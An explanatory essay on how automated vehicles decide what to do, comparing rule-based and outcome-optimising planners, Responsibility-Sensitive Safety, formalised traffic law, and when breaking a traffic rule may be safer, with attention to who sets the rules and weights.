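# Rules or outcomes in automated vehicles, and who defines the best outcome

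## How an automated vehicle decides what to do

An automated vehicle performs the whole driving task, at least under stated conditions such as a particular city or a range of weather. Its software has to make the decisions a human driver makes, most of them routine, such as how far to stay behind the car in front, when to give way, and whether to pull out round an obstruction.

Engineers can build that software in two broad ways. In a rule-based design, conditions fixed in advance permit or forbid each action. In an outcome-optimising design, the software predicts the results of several possible actions, scores them and carries out the action with the best score. Many current systems combine the two. People have to write the rules and their exceptions or define what "best" means, because sensors cannot measure either.

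### Passing a stationary van

When a delivery van is stopped in the lane of a two-way street, a human driver slows, checks for oncoming traffic and pulls out round it. An automated vehicle carries out the same manoeuvre in four stages.

The first step is perception, in which software turns sensor data into a list of objects with positions, sizes and speeds, and a picture of where the road is. Waymo, a driverless-taxi company that began as Google's self-driving car project, combines three kinds of sensor. According to its *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), cameras read signs and traffic lights, lidar (laser ranging) measures the shape of the scene, and radar tracks the speed of objects, even in rain and fog. On this street, the result might be a stationary van 40 metres ahead and an oncoming car.

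Prediction then estimates where each of those objects will be over the next few seconds. The van will probably stay put, and the oncoming car will probably draw level with the van in about five seconds.

The planner, the part of the driving system that chooses the vehicle's next movements, compares candidate trajectories. A trajectory is a path together with the speeds along it. In *Old-School Planners Drive (Sometimes) Better Than Learned Ones*, Look (2026) tested planners that output six points spaced half a second apart, so each plan covers three seconds of driving.

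Control, the last stage, converts the chosen trajectory into steering, throttle and braking. Then the cycle starts again. Bagnell (2024) explains in *AI Alignment* that the software at Aurora, a developer of self-driving trucks, proposes and ranks options "many times per second". The vehicle can therefore change its plan partway through a manoeuvre, for example if the van moves off.

### Rules, constraints and costs

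The open-source project Autoware publishes a planner that handles this case, and Autoware's *Avoidance module for static objects* sets out its conditions. The module may pass an object only if it belongs to a listed class and counts as stopped. An object counts as moving if it stays above a threshold speed for longer than a set time. If the van has pulled over towards the kerb, the module passes it at once. If the van has stopped at a junction, or has a lane on either side of it, the module never passes it. A van standing squarely in the lane counts as ambiguous, and the module passes it only if an engineer has enabled a setting that allows it. Each condition is a rule because it permits or forbids an action regardless of the benefit of doing otherwise.

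If the van qualifies, Autoware leaves a gap made up of a hard margin and a soft margin. In the example settings, the hard margin is 0.2 metres for a vehicle that has merely paused and 0.7 metres for a parked one, because somebody may open a door or step out. The soft margin adds up to 0.3 metres and shrinks towards zero when the street is narrow, so the vehicle passes a parked van with between 0.7 and 1.0 metres to spare. The hard margin is a hard constraint, meaning a condition that no gain elsewhere can outweigh. If the vehicle cannot keep 0.7 metres from the parked van, this module produces no path, and a separate stopping function takes over.

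*Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (Manas, Keser and Knoll, 2025) describes how engineers write traffic law into the software in both forms. Some legal duties become inequalities that every trajectory must satisfy, and others become penalties that a trajectory can incur and still be chosen if it does well enough on other counts. One rule in the survey, which fits the case of the van, forbids crossing a solid line except to get past a stalled vehicle, and then only with caution.

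Penalties belong to a cost function, the formula that turns a predicted result into a number for the planner to make as small as possible. A weight is the number that fixes how much one item in the formula counts against another. Le Large, Steiner and colleagues (2026), in *Mosaic*, published theirs. The core of it is a score, which they turn into a cost by putting a minus sign in front:

score = (7 × time to collision + 5 × progress + 2 × comfort) ÷ 14

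Each item is scored from 0 (bad) to 1 (good). As an example with invented figures, suppose the planner has two options at the van. Pulling out at once scores 0.9 for progress, 0.5 for time to collision because of the oncoming car, and 1 for comfort. Hanging back scores 0.3, 1 and 1 on the same items. The overall scores are 0.71 for pulling out and 0.75 for hanging back, so the vehicle waits. If the weight on time to collision is halved from 7 to 3.5 and nothing on the street changes, the overall scores become 0.79 and 0.67, and the vehicle pulls out.

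Averages can hide that sensitivity. When Le Large and colleagues halved and doubled the two larger weights, their overall result on 1,118 simulated scenarios changed by at most 0.33 points out of 100. A stable average is reassuring about the system as a whole, but it doesn't show how many individual decisions changed.

The full formula also multiplies the score by factors for collision, leaving the road and driving against traffic. A zero on any of them makes the total zero, so they can act as hard constraints. But for stationary objects the collision factor never falls below 0.5, so on that factor alone, driving into the van would at most halve a trajectory's score. The software rules out collisions mainly through a separate check, which rejects every trajectory on which the software predicts an at-fault collision within two seconds.

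### Form of instruction and software technique

Papers on vehicle planning usually sort planners into "rule-based" and "learned". These labels are misleading because they combine two separate questions. The first is whether an instruction is a condition to obey or a result to improve, and the second is whether engineers wrote it by hand or the software learned it through training.

In the literature on vehicle planners, "rule-based" mostly means hand-written, and the label is applied even to planners that optimise outcomes. PDM-Closed is one such planner. It generates 15 candidates by combining five target speeds with three positions in the lane, simulates and scores them all, and takes the best. Le Large and colleagues call it rule-based, and *Perfect Prediction or Plenty of Proposals?* (2025) does too, while noting that the planner selects by cost function. *Prediction-Driven Motion Planning*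 (2025) goes further and defines rule-based methods as those that use "predefined rules or optimization techniques".

A learned planner gets its behaviour from training on driving data or simulated reward, but rules can still constrain it. Le Large and colleagues applied their two-second collision check, with hard braking as the fallback, to proposals from FlowDrive*, a mainly learned planner. At-fault collisions fell from 25 to 15 across the 1,118 scenarios. With the same check, collisions for PDM-Closed fell from 25 to 17. Part of the improvement comes from the fallback, which brakes about twice as hard as the planners' original emergency stop.

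Hand-written planners can also optimise, sometimes better than learned ones. *Look* replaced only the planner in UniAD, a well-known learned driving model, with each of sixteen textbook planners and compared the results in simulation. In one scene, a car stands 20 metres ahead. UniAD's own planner drives into it after four seconds, while the best textbook planner, which minimises a hand-written cost function, goes round it on the left. Over 80 scenarios with a standing car, UniAD's planner hit the car in 31 and the best textbook planner in 13. However, the best textbook planner had no advantage against cars that steer straight at the vehicle, and seven of the sixteen scored worse overall than UniAD's.

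Look's planners also combine writing and training. Their formulas are hand-written, but an automated search set the weights, partly by how closely the resulting plans matched human driving. Bagnell describes training that goes further at Aurora, where the software learns the cost function itself from expert human drivers and engineers add written "invariants", such as a ban on leaving the roadway.

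A rule-checker can involve learning too. Waymo describes its validation layer as a separate AI-based system that tests each proposed trajectory against physical limits and traffic law. All four combinations therefore exist:

| | Hand-written | Learned |
|---|---|---|
| Condition to obey | Hard passing margin (Autoware) | AI-based check against limits and traffic law (Waymo) |
| Result to improve | Score with published weights (Le Large and colleagues) | Cost learned from expert drivers (Bagnell) |

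The distinction matters for responsibility because a person can read a hand-written weight and dispute it. Somebody also chose the drivers, data and training method behind a learned cost, but those choices can't be found in a single line of code.

### How present systems are built

Waymo's vehicles use learned models for most steps between sensing and action. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes one component that fuses sensor data for fast reactions and another, a model trained on images and language, that interprets unusual scenes. Both feed a decoder that predicts other road users' behaviour and generates trajectories. A separate validation layer in the vehicle then checks the trajectories. Waymo trains the driving model partly in simulation, with rewards and penalties for its actions.

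The chip company NVIDIA sells a system with a similar split. In the Mercedes-Benz CLA, a learned stack does the core driving, while what NVIDIA calls a "parallel classical safety stack" supplies guardrails. The CLA is a driver-assistance product, not an automated vehicle, because the human driver remains in charge, but it shows where a large supplier thinks the design is heading.

Developers disagree about how much structure a system needs around its learned core. Srikanth Thirumalai, Waymo's vice president of onboard software, told Axios that competitors' growing reliance on single "end-to-end" systems brings risks (*Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving*, 2026), though he has a commercial interest in that view. The dispute is also narrower than the term "end-to-end" suggests, because such systems can have plenty of internal structure, according to *Planning-Oriented End-to-End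 Autonomous Driving* (2026). The paper calls a system end-to-end when training optimises the whole mapping from inputs to a driving action or plan. Aurora predicted in 2024 that systems described as end-to-end would turn out not to be so in practice.

### Judgements in ordinary driving

The ethical debate about driverless cars began in the early 2010s, when philosophers imagined crashes in which a car must hit either a child or an old woman, or could save a school bus by driving its own passenger off a cliff. They made the cases far-fetched on purpose, to show that a programmer who decides how strongly a car should avoid each kind of collision is making a moral choice. The programmer makes this choice in advance, with time to think, and no measurement can settle it.

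The same point holds for the van, where no one's life is in immediate danger. On a narrow street, leaving more room for a person who may open the van's door leaves less room for oncoming traffic. Autoware sets that balance with its 0.7 metres. PDM-Closed sets it differently because its candidates never lie more than a metre from the centre of the lane, so whoever draws up the list of candidates makes some of the decision before the scoring starts. A metre is too little to clear a van in the middle of the lane, which probably explains part of PDM-Closed's score of 9 out of 100 on ten simulated scenarios that call for overtaking a parked vehicle. FlowDrive* scored only 27.

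Choosing a following distance requires judgment, because the law often demands only a "safe" or "sufficient" gap. Manas and colleagues report several ways of quantifying it: a two-second threshold, a German rule of thumb that sets the gap in metres at half the speed in km/h, and figures based on how people drive. The German rule gives a gap of 1.8 seconds at any speed. At 100 km/h, that is 50 metres, compared with about 56 under the two-second threshold. A longer gap gives more time to brake, but it also takes up more road and encourages other drivers to cut in. Aurora observes that the traffic code does not specify how quickly a driver should slow down when another vehicle cuts in.

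Speed raises the same difficulty. One group in the survey by Manas and colleagues allows a 5 per cent tolerance over the limit, to match how police enforce it. Yet even a lawful speed may be too fast beside a crowded pavement. In Autoware's *Tuning planning*, engineers chose a cruising speed of 15 km/h for a small vehicle on a university campus with many pedestrians.

Even deciding what counts as an obstacle involves judgement. Look's planners route a path round most standing vehicles, but treat one that is centred in the lane and aligned with it as a vehicle that may just be waiting in traffic. Waymo gives the example of a burning vehicle beside a clear lane, where a sensible driver turns round even though there is room to pass. Animals are harder, because braking hard for a cat protects the cat at some risk to the people in the car behind, and somebody has to decide how much risk is acceptable.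 Jones (2025) reported in *Waymo opens up about safety tech as autonomous cars face scrutiny* that Waymo published its account of its models after a few deadly incidents involving pets.

### Who can set the terms

A specifier is anyone with the authority to set the rules, weights or thresholds the vehicle uses to decide what to do. Several parties share that authority.

Legislators write the traffic code, usually in language vague enough to need interpretation, and courts make some of it more precise. For instance, researchers relied on court rulings to translate the German duty to keep a "sufficient distance" into formal logic. Regulators decide which vehicles may go on the road and what evidence a company must provide first.

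The developer, the company that designs the driving system and is responsible for its approval, controls most of the steps between the statute and the vehicle's actions. It chooses the candidate actions, the weights, the training data and the rewards, and it decides which checks can overrule the planner.

Whoever deploys the system can also change much of its behaviour if the developer leaves the settings open. The campus engineers cut Autoware's soft margin for cars from 0.5 to 0.3 metres, stopped the vehicle from steering round pedestrians (a separate module still stops it for obstacles) and barred it from using the opposite lane. That last change took one line in a settings file. With it, the vehicle no longer pulls out round the van, but stops behind the van whenever its own lane is too narrow to pass. Autoware also has a manual mode in which the vehicle proposes a way round and waits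 for a human operator to approve it. A taxi fleet operator or the owner of a private car could have similar control, but only as far as the developer and the law allow.

The public has the least direct influence on how an automated vehicle behaves. It elects the legislators. Waymo also uses feedback from riders and communities, among other signals, to find driving that needs improvement, but the company decides what to change in response.

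## Following rules

In a rule-based design, each rule is a test, fixed in advance, that a candidate action passes or fails depending on the positions and speeds of everything nearby. If several actions pass, the planner still needs a way to choose among them, often a cost function, and if none passes, it needs a fallback such as braking to a stop.

### The case for fixed conditions

Rules make a vehicle easier for others to predict. Someone waiting at a side road can pull out with more confidence if every approaching vehicle follows the same known rules. *Compatibility and future-proof testing for multi-agent systems* (Li, Fiaschi and colleagues, 2026) describes one form of such rules, called a behavioural contract. The contract specifies how each vehicle must behave, given certain behaviour from the others, and its designers choose the terms so that traffic as a whole is safe if every vehicle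 complies. Developers don't have to show each other their software, which is useful when as many as 26 companies have permits to test automated vehicles on California's public roads and a single over-the-air update can change two million vehicles overnight.

Vehicles that each pass the same test can still be unsafe together. Li and colleagues illustrate this with points on a sheet of paper, where two points count as safe if they lie within a set distance of each other. A regulator publishes one reference point, and two developers place their own points at the full permitted distance from it, on opposite sides. Both pass, but their points are twice the permitted distance apart. UN Regulation 157 includes a scripted family of cut-in manoeuvres that an automated lane-keeping system must handle. Passing is evidence that a system can handle those manoeuvres, but weaker evidence of how two approved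 systems will cope with each other.

A fixed condition also gives engineers something to prove. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017), by Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua of Mobileye, a driving technology company, argues that road mileage alone can't show that a car is safe enough. The three researchers put the chance of a fatal accident at about one in a million per hour of human driving, so matching that record would take more than 30 million miles of testing at an average of 30 mph. They assume that the public will want machines to be a thousand times safer, which raises the figure to 30 billion miles, and any change to the planning software would restart the count. Waymo has reported 200 million driverless miles, well past the first figure but under one per cent of the second. If the public accepted a tenfold improvement instead, the requirement would be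 about 300 million miles, which is within reach of a large fleet.

After an incident, investigators can compare the vehicle's recorded path with the condition it was supposed to meet. Manas and colleagues give the example of a log entry showing that a vehicle crossed a lane boundary by 0.2 metres to avoid an obstacle. Such an entry records the violation and its size, but legal fault also depends on other factors.

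### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues designed Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of rules intended to make safety provable. RSS is a mathematical interpretation of the duty of care, the legal principle that people must take reasonable care when their actions could harm others. It is based on five common-sense rules: don't hit the car in front, don't cut in recklessly, don't take right of way that others haven't given, be careful where you can't see, and avoid an accident if you can do so without causing another.

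The first rule requires a minimum following distance. Suppose the car in front suddenly brakes as hard as anyone could reasonably expect. The car behind takes a moment to respond, and at worst it is speeding up during that moment. Then it brakes too. The gap is long enough if the rear car stops before it reaches the front one:

minimum gap = distance covered while responding + rear car's braking distance − front car's braking distance

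In symbols, this is

d = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)² ÷ 2b − u² ÷ 2B

where v and u are the speeds of the rear and front cars and ρ is the response time. The rear car accelerates at no more than a during that time and then brakes at b or harder. The front car brakes at no more than B. If the answer is negative, the minimum gap is zero.

Take two cars at 20 m/s (72 km/h), a response time of 0.5 seconds, acceleration of 2 m/s² and front braking of 8 m/s². While responding, the rear car covers 10 metres at its original speed and another 0.25 metres through acceleration, which leaves it travelling at 21 m/s. The front car stops in 25 metres. The only thing left to settle is how hard the rear car will brake:

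| | Rear car brakes at 4 m/s² | Rear car brakes at 6 m/s² |
|---|---|---|
| Distance while responding | 10.25 m | 10.25 m |
| Rear car's braking distance | 55.1 m | 36.75 m |
| Front car's braking distance | −25 m | −25 m |
| Minimum gap | 40.4 m | 22 m |

The road, speeds and rule are the same in both columns, but one gap is nearly twice the other. At this speed, the two-second threshold gives 40 metres and the German half-the-speedometer rule gives 36, so the RSS gap can be close to common advice or far below it, depending on one setting. People choose the numbers in a rule, just as they choose the weights in a cost function. The choice here also affects braking, because a car that follows at 22 metres has to brake at 6 m/s² or harder once the gap becomes too short, which is rougher on its passengers and on whoever is behind.

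Given these numbers, the proof is short. RSS calls a situation dangerous when the gap drops below the minimum. The rear car may then accelerate at no more than *a* until the response time is up, after which it must brake at *b* or harder until the gap is safe again or it has stopped. Two cars can't collide without first entering the dangerous state. When they enter it, the gap is just long enough for the required response to work, so the rear car either regains a safe gap or stops in time. The same argument applies whenever the gap becomes dangerous again. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) reports a proof of the lengthwise part of RSS in a theorem prover, a program that checks each step of a proof. The project also compiled the model into Python by a method that carries the proof over to the code.

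The guarantee holds only if its assumptions do. If the front car brakes harder than B, the rear car can obey every rule and still hit it. The distance proof also assumes the measured speeds and positions are correct, and Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues deal with sensor errors in a separate part of their model. They want regulators to set the values, because each one determines what one driver may assume about another. *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) interprets RSS as an obligation to avoid aggressive driving and a permission to drive assertively, and treats the boundary between the two as a social matter. That seems right, because physics gives the stopping distance for any braking rate but doesn't determine which rate drivers should be ready for.

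### How IEEE 2846 treats the assumptions

The engineering body IEEE published a standard on these assumptions, IEEE 2846, in April 2022. It covers "reasonably foreseeable" behaviour by other road users, which IEEE (2022) defines as behaviour that is "technically possible and with a credible or measurable rate of occurrence". For each of several common situations, the standard lists the quantities that a developer must make an assumption about. When one vehicle follows another, the quantity is the maximum braking of the vehicle in front (B in the RSS formula), which the standard gives a symbol but does not assign a value.

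In January 2022 the working group knew of only two such figures in regulation. German rules allowed a system to assume that vehicles ahead brake at no more than 10 m/s², and the UN rules for automated lane keeping classed any braking by the system above 5 m/s² as an emergency manoeuvre. Using the German figure in the example above would add 5 metres to both gaps. The range is much wider for pedestrians. The studies that the group reviewed include average speeds of 1.5 and 1.9 m/s on crosswalks and a maximum running speed of 12.4 m/s, which is a champion sprinter's pace. A vehicle that had to allow for that speed at every kerb would have to drive very slowly through town.

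Developers still have to choose the bounds even when they have measurements of real traffic. In *Extraction of Road Users' Behavior From Realistic Data*, Certad, Tschernuth and Olaverri-Monreal (2023) estimated the bounds from nearly three hours of drone video of a German university campus with a 50 km/h limit. In 328 cases of one vehicle following another, the hardest braking by the vehicle in front was about 2 m/s². If a developer used that value as B in the 20 m/s example, the minimum gap would be 1.5 metres, which is too close at 72 km/h. This gap is calculated directly from the cars' motion, because the formula above assumes that the front car brakes harder than the rear one. The quiet campus traffic included no emergency stops, so the hardest braking observed is a poor guide to the hardest that a driver should expect.

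IEEE's working group has since completed an amendment and a separate guide, IEEE 3321-2024, on finding and validating values. It states that the standard doesn't guarantee the safety of the whole system and doesn't cover errors in perception or prediction. Li and colleagues add that the standard includes no procedure for assessing conformity and no requirements for the vehicle's own behavior. The developer therefore chooses the values unless a regulator sets them.

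### From traffic law to formula

RSS covers a small part of driving. To build the traffic code into a vehicle, engineers have to turn its sentences into conditions that software can check, and many of those conditions concern the order of events. Temporal logic can express that order because it adds words such as "always", "next" and "until" to the ordinary "and", "or" and "not".

Esterle, Gressenbuch and Knoll (2020), in *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability*, worked through the German rules for dual carriageways. One of them is that drivers may overtake only on the left. The code doesn't define overtaking, so the researchers followed court rulings under which simply passing a vehicle is enough. They then collected the exceptions. Drivers may pass on the right in a lane that diverges from the main carriageway, in an acceleration lane, in dense traffic, and in built-up areas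 except on motorways. The exceptions go into the first half of the formula as conditions for the rule to apply, and the forbidden sequence goes into the second half. With words in place of the logical symbols, the result is:

ALWAYS: IF (not in a diverging lane AND not in an acceleration lane AND not in dense traffic AND (not in a built-up area OR on a motorway)) THEN NOT (behind AND NEXT (behind UNTIL (to the right UNTIL in front)))

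The second half describes a car that starts behind another, stays behind until it is on the other's right, and stays on the right until it is in front. A car that does this on an open motorway breaks the rule. In a queue, the first half is false, so the car complies whichever side it passes on. Without the inner brackets around "not in a built-up area OR on a motorway", the usual order of operations would make the ban apply on every motorway, including in queues and on acceleration lanes.

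Software can't check the formula until someone defines its terms. German law doesn't define dense traffic numerically, so Esterle and colleagues counted traffic as dense when at least eight other vehicles were within 20 metres. The formula also omits an exception they found for deceleration lanes beside slow or stationary traffic, although the dense-traffic condition would cover many of those cases.

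A program then converts the formula into a small state machine that checks the scene at each time step and flags any violation. Esterle and colleagues ran their rules on recordings of human drivers merging in Germany and China. About one lane change in four did not leave a safe distance to the vehicle behind. German drivers were too close to the vehicle in front about 8 per cent of the time, and Chinese drivers about 4 per cent. The recordings also tested the formulas, because a rule that almost everyone seemed to break would probably contain a mistake.

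A monitor that watches only completed movements detects a violation of the passing rule only once the car is already in front, too late to prevent it. The systems that Manas and colleagues survey therefore also check the planned trajectory against the formulas and reject a plan that fails. In some of this work, researchers have proved the checking software correct.

The logic in this example can express order but not duration. For rules that involve lengths of time, *TR2MTL* (2024) recommends metric and signal temporal logic. Signal temporal logic can also measure how far a vehicle is from breaking a rule. If the required gap is 22 metres, a vehicle at 25 metres scores +3 and one at 20 metres scores −2, so a planner can distinguish a narrow miss from a gross violation.

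The largest gap is incomplete coverage of traffic rules. Manas and colleagues found that most research handles a subset of the rules, such as motorway driving or basic traffic signals, and they call encoding even one country's full code "daunting". Esterle and colleagues deferred lane choice and right of way to later work. Each jurisdiction also needs its own version because the rules differ; for example, a right turn on red is legal in most US states but illegal in some countries. Somebody has to update every version when the law changes.

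### Vague words in the law

Critics of rule-based design can point out that much of traffic law is too imprecise to translate into code. Drafters use terms such as "due care" and "reasonable distance" so that courts can fit them to the circumstances.

Language models speed up the translation of traffic rules into code, but they don't make vague terms precise. *Structured Four-Stage Legal Translation* (Zin, Fungwacharakorn and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-4.1, a 2025 model, on translating twenty rules that German courts had derived from the solid white line into a logic programming language. The best of three methods got 15 right. All three failed on the rule that a driver must not begin to overtake if the lane is too narrow to do it without crossing the line. A newer model might well translate that rule correctly. But where a rule contained a vague term, GPT-4.1 often produced a label such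 as "safe distance" without a number, and no model can fix that by translating better, because the statute doesn't give a number.

Courts have filled some of the gaps. German law requires a "substantially higher" speed for overtaking, and a court set the minimum speed advantage for trucks at 10 km/h. Esterle and colleagues used the same figure for cars because they found no other. Many delivery vans would break one of the twenty rules in Zin and colleagues' set, which forbids drivers to stop on the carriageway with less than 3 metres between the vehicle and the solid line. Where courts have not ruled, engineers can use data. Manas and colleagues describe one project that used hundreds of recorded lane changes to work out how far a car can drift sideways before it interferes with others.

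The objection also applies to an outcome-optimising planner, which needs a figure for "too close" as well. In a learned planner, people may be unable to find that figure. But a fixed threshold does lose the flexibility that the drafters wanted. Engineers can add separate values for rain, ice or a school street, but only for the circumstances they think of.

### Rules that conflict

A planner that treats every rule as absolute has no permitted action when two of them clash. Esterle and colleagues found such a clash in the German traffic code. On motorways, traffic on the main carriageway has right of way, but where a lane ends, drivers in the continuing lane must let the others in one at a time (a zipper merge). The code doesn't make the zipper merge an exception to right of way. If two vehicles follow different rules, both may go or both may wait. When drivers collided, German courts have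 often split the blame.

RSS has the same trouble at junctions. Where all lanes run parallel, a car can work out its response to each neighbour separately and obey the strictest. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues avoided requirements that would prevent this, such as a duty to speed up when someone approaches fast from behind, because the car might have to brake for the vehicle ahead at the same moment. Where routes merge or cross, the separate responses can still contradict each other, so the researchers had to add further definitions for those places.

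Writing the rules formally exposes conflicts before a vehicle meets them on the road. *Towards a Digital Highway Code* (2022) proposes modelling traffic rules as timed automata, which are state diagrams with clocks, and running several together to see which ones conflict. Legislators can then repair the wording, or developers can rank the rules so that one overrides another. This is an advantage over a vague human code, but Manas and colleagues note that the number of situations to check grows too quickly for an exhaustive search, so a rare combination of obscure rules could still be missed. Automatic translation doesn't supply the ranking. In Zin and colleagues' test, GPT-4.1 captured many "unless" clauses but didn't consistently establish which of two conflicting rules took priority.

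### Caution that blocks the road

Sometimes the only action the rules permit is to wait. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues warn that a planner that assumes the car in front could stop instantly has to treat every moving car as stationary. In their worked example, the gap would grow from 40 to 65 metres, or from 22 to 47. On a busy road, other drivers would keep filling a gap of that size. Similarly, a vehicle that changes lane only when nobody else would need to adjust may never change lane in heavy traffic. Obstructing traffic can itself be an offence. In Germany, for example, drivers must not go so slowly, without good reason, that they impede the flow of traffic.

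Most of this comes from the settings, which developers or regulators can change without abandoning rules. Certad and colleagues cite a simulation study of RSS in which assertive driving gave the highest utility while staying within the safety boundaries. The designers of RSS wanted agile driving from the start because they expected an overcautious vehicle to confuse human drivers.

Four-way stops are harder to fix. Drivers there often settle who goes next by edging forward, and Manas and colleagues warn that a vehicle that never does so could wait indefinitely. Developers could add a rule that lets the vehicle edge forward after a few seconds. But edging into the junction too early is sometimes a traffic violation, which developers have no authority to permit.

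## When breaking a traffic rule is safer

Human drivers break traffic rules to avoid crashes, to save time, or because everyone else does. Only some of these reasons could justify programming an automated vehicle to do the same.

### Justified violations

A justified violation is a deliberate breach of a traffic rule that, on the evidence available at the time, exposes people to less risk than any lawful option, including slowing down or stopping. A breach is an error if the software misread the scene or its designers got the priorities wrong, and a convenience if it mainly saves time. Other breaches copy the habits of human drivers, such as the rolling stops Tesla once programmed into its cars. These aren't safe just because drivers come to expect them.

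Suppose the stationary delivery van is beside a solid centre line. If the van has broken down, the solid-line rule's exception for stalled vehicles makes crossing lawful. If its driver is delivering parcels, the exception doesn't apply, and an automated vehicle that crosses rather than waiting a few minutes does so for convenience. But if the automated vehicle has had to stop just past a blind bend, a driver coming up behind might not see it in time. Waiting is then more dangerous than crossing if the oncoming lane is clear, so crossing is justified.

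There is a stronger case for mounting the pavement to let an ambulance pass, because a patient could die if it is delayed. *Ethics of automated vehicles* (Reed, Leiman and colleagues, 2021) examines this case along with speeding. It draws on published responses to a consultation by the Law Commission of England and Wales, a law-reform body, which had received 178 replies. The British law it quotes makes it an offence to drive on a footpath, but excuses a driver who does so to save a life, put out a fire or meet a similar emergency. There is very little case law on what this exception covers, and the Highway Code, the official guide for road users, advises drivers not to mount the kerb for an emergency vehicle.

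A small majority of respondents would let an automated vehicle mount the kerb at low speed. More supported it as a last resort to avoid a collision, but only about a third accepted it to keep traffic moving. Opponents worried about children and about people who couldn't see, hear or dodge an approaching car. The violation is therefore justified only if there is nowhere on the road to pull in, the vehicle can tell that the pavement is clear, and it moves at about walking pace.

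Matching the surrounding traffic at 80 mph where the limit is 65 is mostly habit. There is a safety argument for it, since other cars would approach a vehicle driving at the limit 15 mph faster than it was moving, and frustrated drivers might overtake dangerously. But at 80 mph the vehicle has about 50% more energy in a crash, and if it brakes at 6 m/s² it takes 107 metres to stop instead of 70. It can usually stay in the slow lane at 65. Even the respondents who would allow some speeding didn't want automated vehicles to go well over the limit, and some suggested allowing it for a maximum of 5 or 10 seconds. Others feared that any tolerance would become the real limit.

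Exceeding the speed limit for a few seconds can be safer during an overtake. Suppose a vehicle on a two-lane road with a 60 mph limit is overtaking a lorry doing 50 mph. It still has to gain 20 metres on the lorry when a car appears ahead, coming towards it at 60 mph. At the limit, the vehicle needs about 4.5 seconds to get past, and the oncoming car has to be at least 240 metres away. At 65 mph, it needs 3 seconds and about 167 metres, ignoring the time it takes to speed up. Some respondents said that a driver who needs extra speed should never have started to overtake, or should drop back. A well-designed planner would rarely need the extra speed, but it can't rule out a car pulling out of a side road halfway through the manoeuvre.

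### A goal function set by the public

Reed and colleagues argue that neither the existing rules nor a special set for automated vehicles can settle such cases. The existing rules rely on the discretion of drivers, who interpret vague wording, and of police, who decide whether a small breach is worth prosecuting. Most lapses by human drivers go unseen, but an automated vehicle records its own speed, position and braking. Even a slight breach would leave evidence, and the authorities would have to decide what to do about every one.

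Obeying traffic rules isn't enough to make driving safe, since a lawful speed can be careless in heavy rain. But a vehicle that breaks the rules is harder to predict. Reed and colleagues cite research by Goodall, who found that automated vehicles were rear-ended at 4.8 times the rate of human-driven ones. Goodall suspected that this was partly because of where and when the automated vehicles stopped at junctions. This is evidence about surprising behaviour more than about rule-breaking, since a lawful stop can surprise the driver behind.

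Reed and colleagues reject the idea of a new code for automated vehicles that spells out the exceptions to traffic rules, partly because organisations and experts disagreed even about speeding and kerbs, which are relatively simple cases. Nobody can list every combination of road, weather and traffic in advance, and a rule that permits speeding "in an emergency" still requires the vehicle to determine whether it is in one. They don't expect training on driving data to solve the problem either. Crashes are rare in that data, and a model that copies drivers doesn't learn why an action was right, which makes its decisions hard to defend in court.

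One proposal is an "ethical goal function", a formula that scores the vehicle's options against values society has agreed on, with safety first. To choose a speed, for example, it might weigh the risk of collision, the state of the road, the weather and the behaviour of other road users. The formula could also account for who is acting and the kind of action, as well as the result.

An international body, perhaps the UN's road-safety forum, would design the common framework. Each country would consult its public and test candidate functions in simulation, and an elected minister would be accountable for the values the country adopted. Developers could still compete on comfort or sportiness within those limits, but users couldn't alter the function. After a crash, the developer would use the function to show why the vehicle acted as it did, and the government could revise the values if the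 public found the result unacceptable. Reed and colleagues see serious problems in reserving the function for emergencies, because somebody would then have to define an emergency, the same problem that made the special code unworkable.

A goal function removes the need to list situations, but it doesn't settle the disagreement. People who can't agree whether a car may mount the kerb for an ambulance would have to agree how much risk to a pedestrian is acceptable to save a patient a minute, which is a harder question to put to the public. Reed and colleagues don't supply a worked function or any weights. They predicted that without a goal function, or a complete overhaul of traffic rules, using automated vehicles in mixed traffic would remain unrealistic. Waymo's 200 million driverless miles are evidence against that. Their warning that, without a public standard, companies would be left to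 make these decisions themselves has held up better.

### Recommendation 4

Reed and colleagues were following up recommendation 4 of a 2020 report that an expert group (Bonnefon and others) wrote for the European Commission. Three of the five researchers (Reed, Palade and Martens) had helped write that report, so their paper isn't independent support for the recommendation.

The group assumed that traffic rules are a means to road safety, so greater safety may sometimes require breaking one. It asked policymakers and researchers to use developers' data to sort the situations where this happens into three kinds. In some, legislators should change the rule to make the safe action lawful. In others, the vehicle should hand the decision to a human. In the rest, the vehicle may break the rule if it can explain why, and the courts decide afterwards whether safety justified it.

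Under the recommendation, comfort and efficiency don't justify breaking a traffic rule. That excludes crossing a solid line to save time, or speeding just to keep up with traffic. The group's example of a permissible breach is mounting a kerb to let an emergency vehicle through. The group wanted every decision to break a rule recorded, and would involve a human only if that person had enough time and information to decide responsibly. German law already gives a human supervisor a part in approving manoeuvres that would break traffic rules.

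Under the recommendation's third option, a court judges the exception after the event, whereas a goal function fixes the values beforehand. A court can consider the facts of the case. But the developer has to release its software before it knows what the court will accept, and may have to pay if it guesses wrong.

### The charge of rule worship

Philosophers had a similar argument about moral rules in the 1950s. J. J. C. Smart, in *Extreme and Restricted Utilitarianism* (1956), attacked the view that people should keep a generally useful rule even when they know that breaking it would do more good. Applied to driving, his argument runs:

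1. Traffic rules are worth having because they prevent harm.
2. In a few situations, keeping a rule causes more harm than breaking it.
3. Sometimes the driver knows that this is one of those situations.
4. The rule's usefulness in other situations is no reason to keep it in this one.

The driver should therefore break the rule. Smart called refusing to do so "rule worship", because it means treating a useful tool as sacred. He did not object to rules of thumb for people who have no time to calculate. His argument starts from the same premise as the expert group's, that traffic rules are only a means to safety.

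A year earlier, in *Two Concepts of Rules* (1955), John Rawls had given a reason to think that a rule's general usefulness may matter in the single case. He distinguished justifying a practice from justifying an act within it. Good consequences can justify having the practice, but its rules determine what a participant may do. A baseball player who has had three strikes can't claim a fourth by arguing that it would be best for everybody. Rawls contrasted such rules with ones that only summarize what has usually worked, which anyone may reconsider in a new case.

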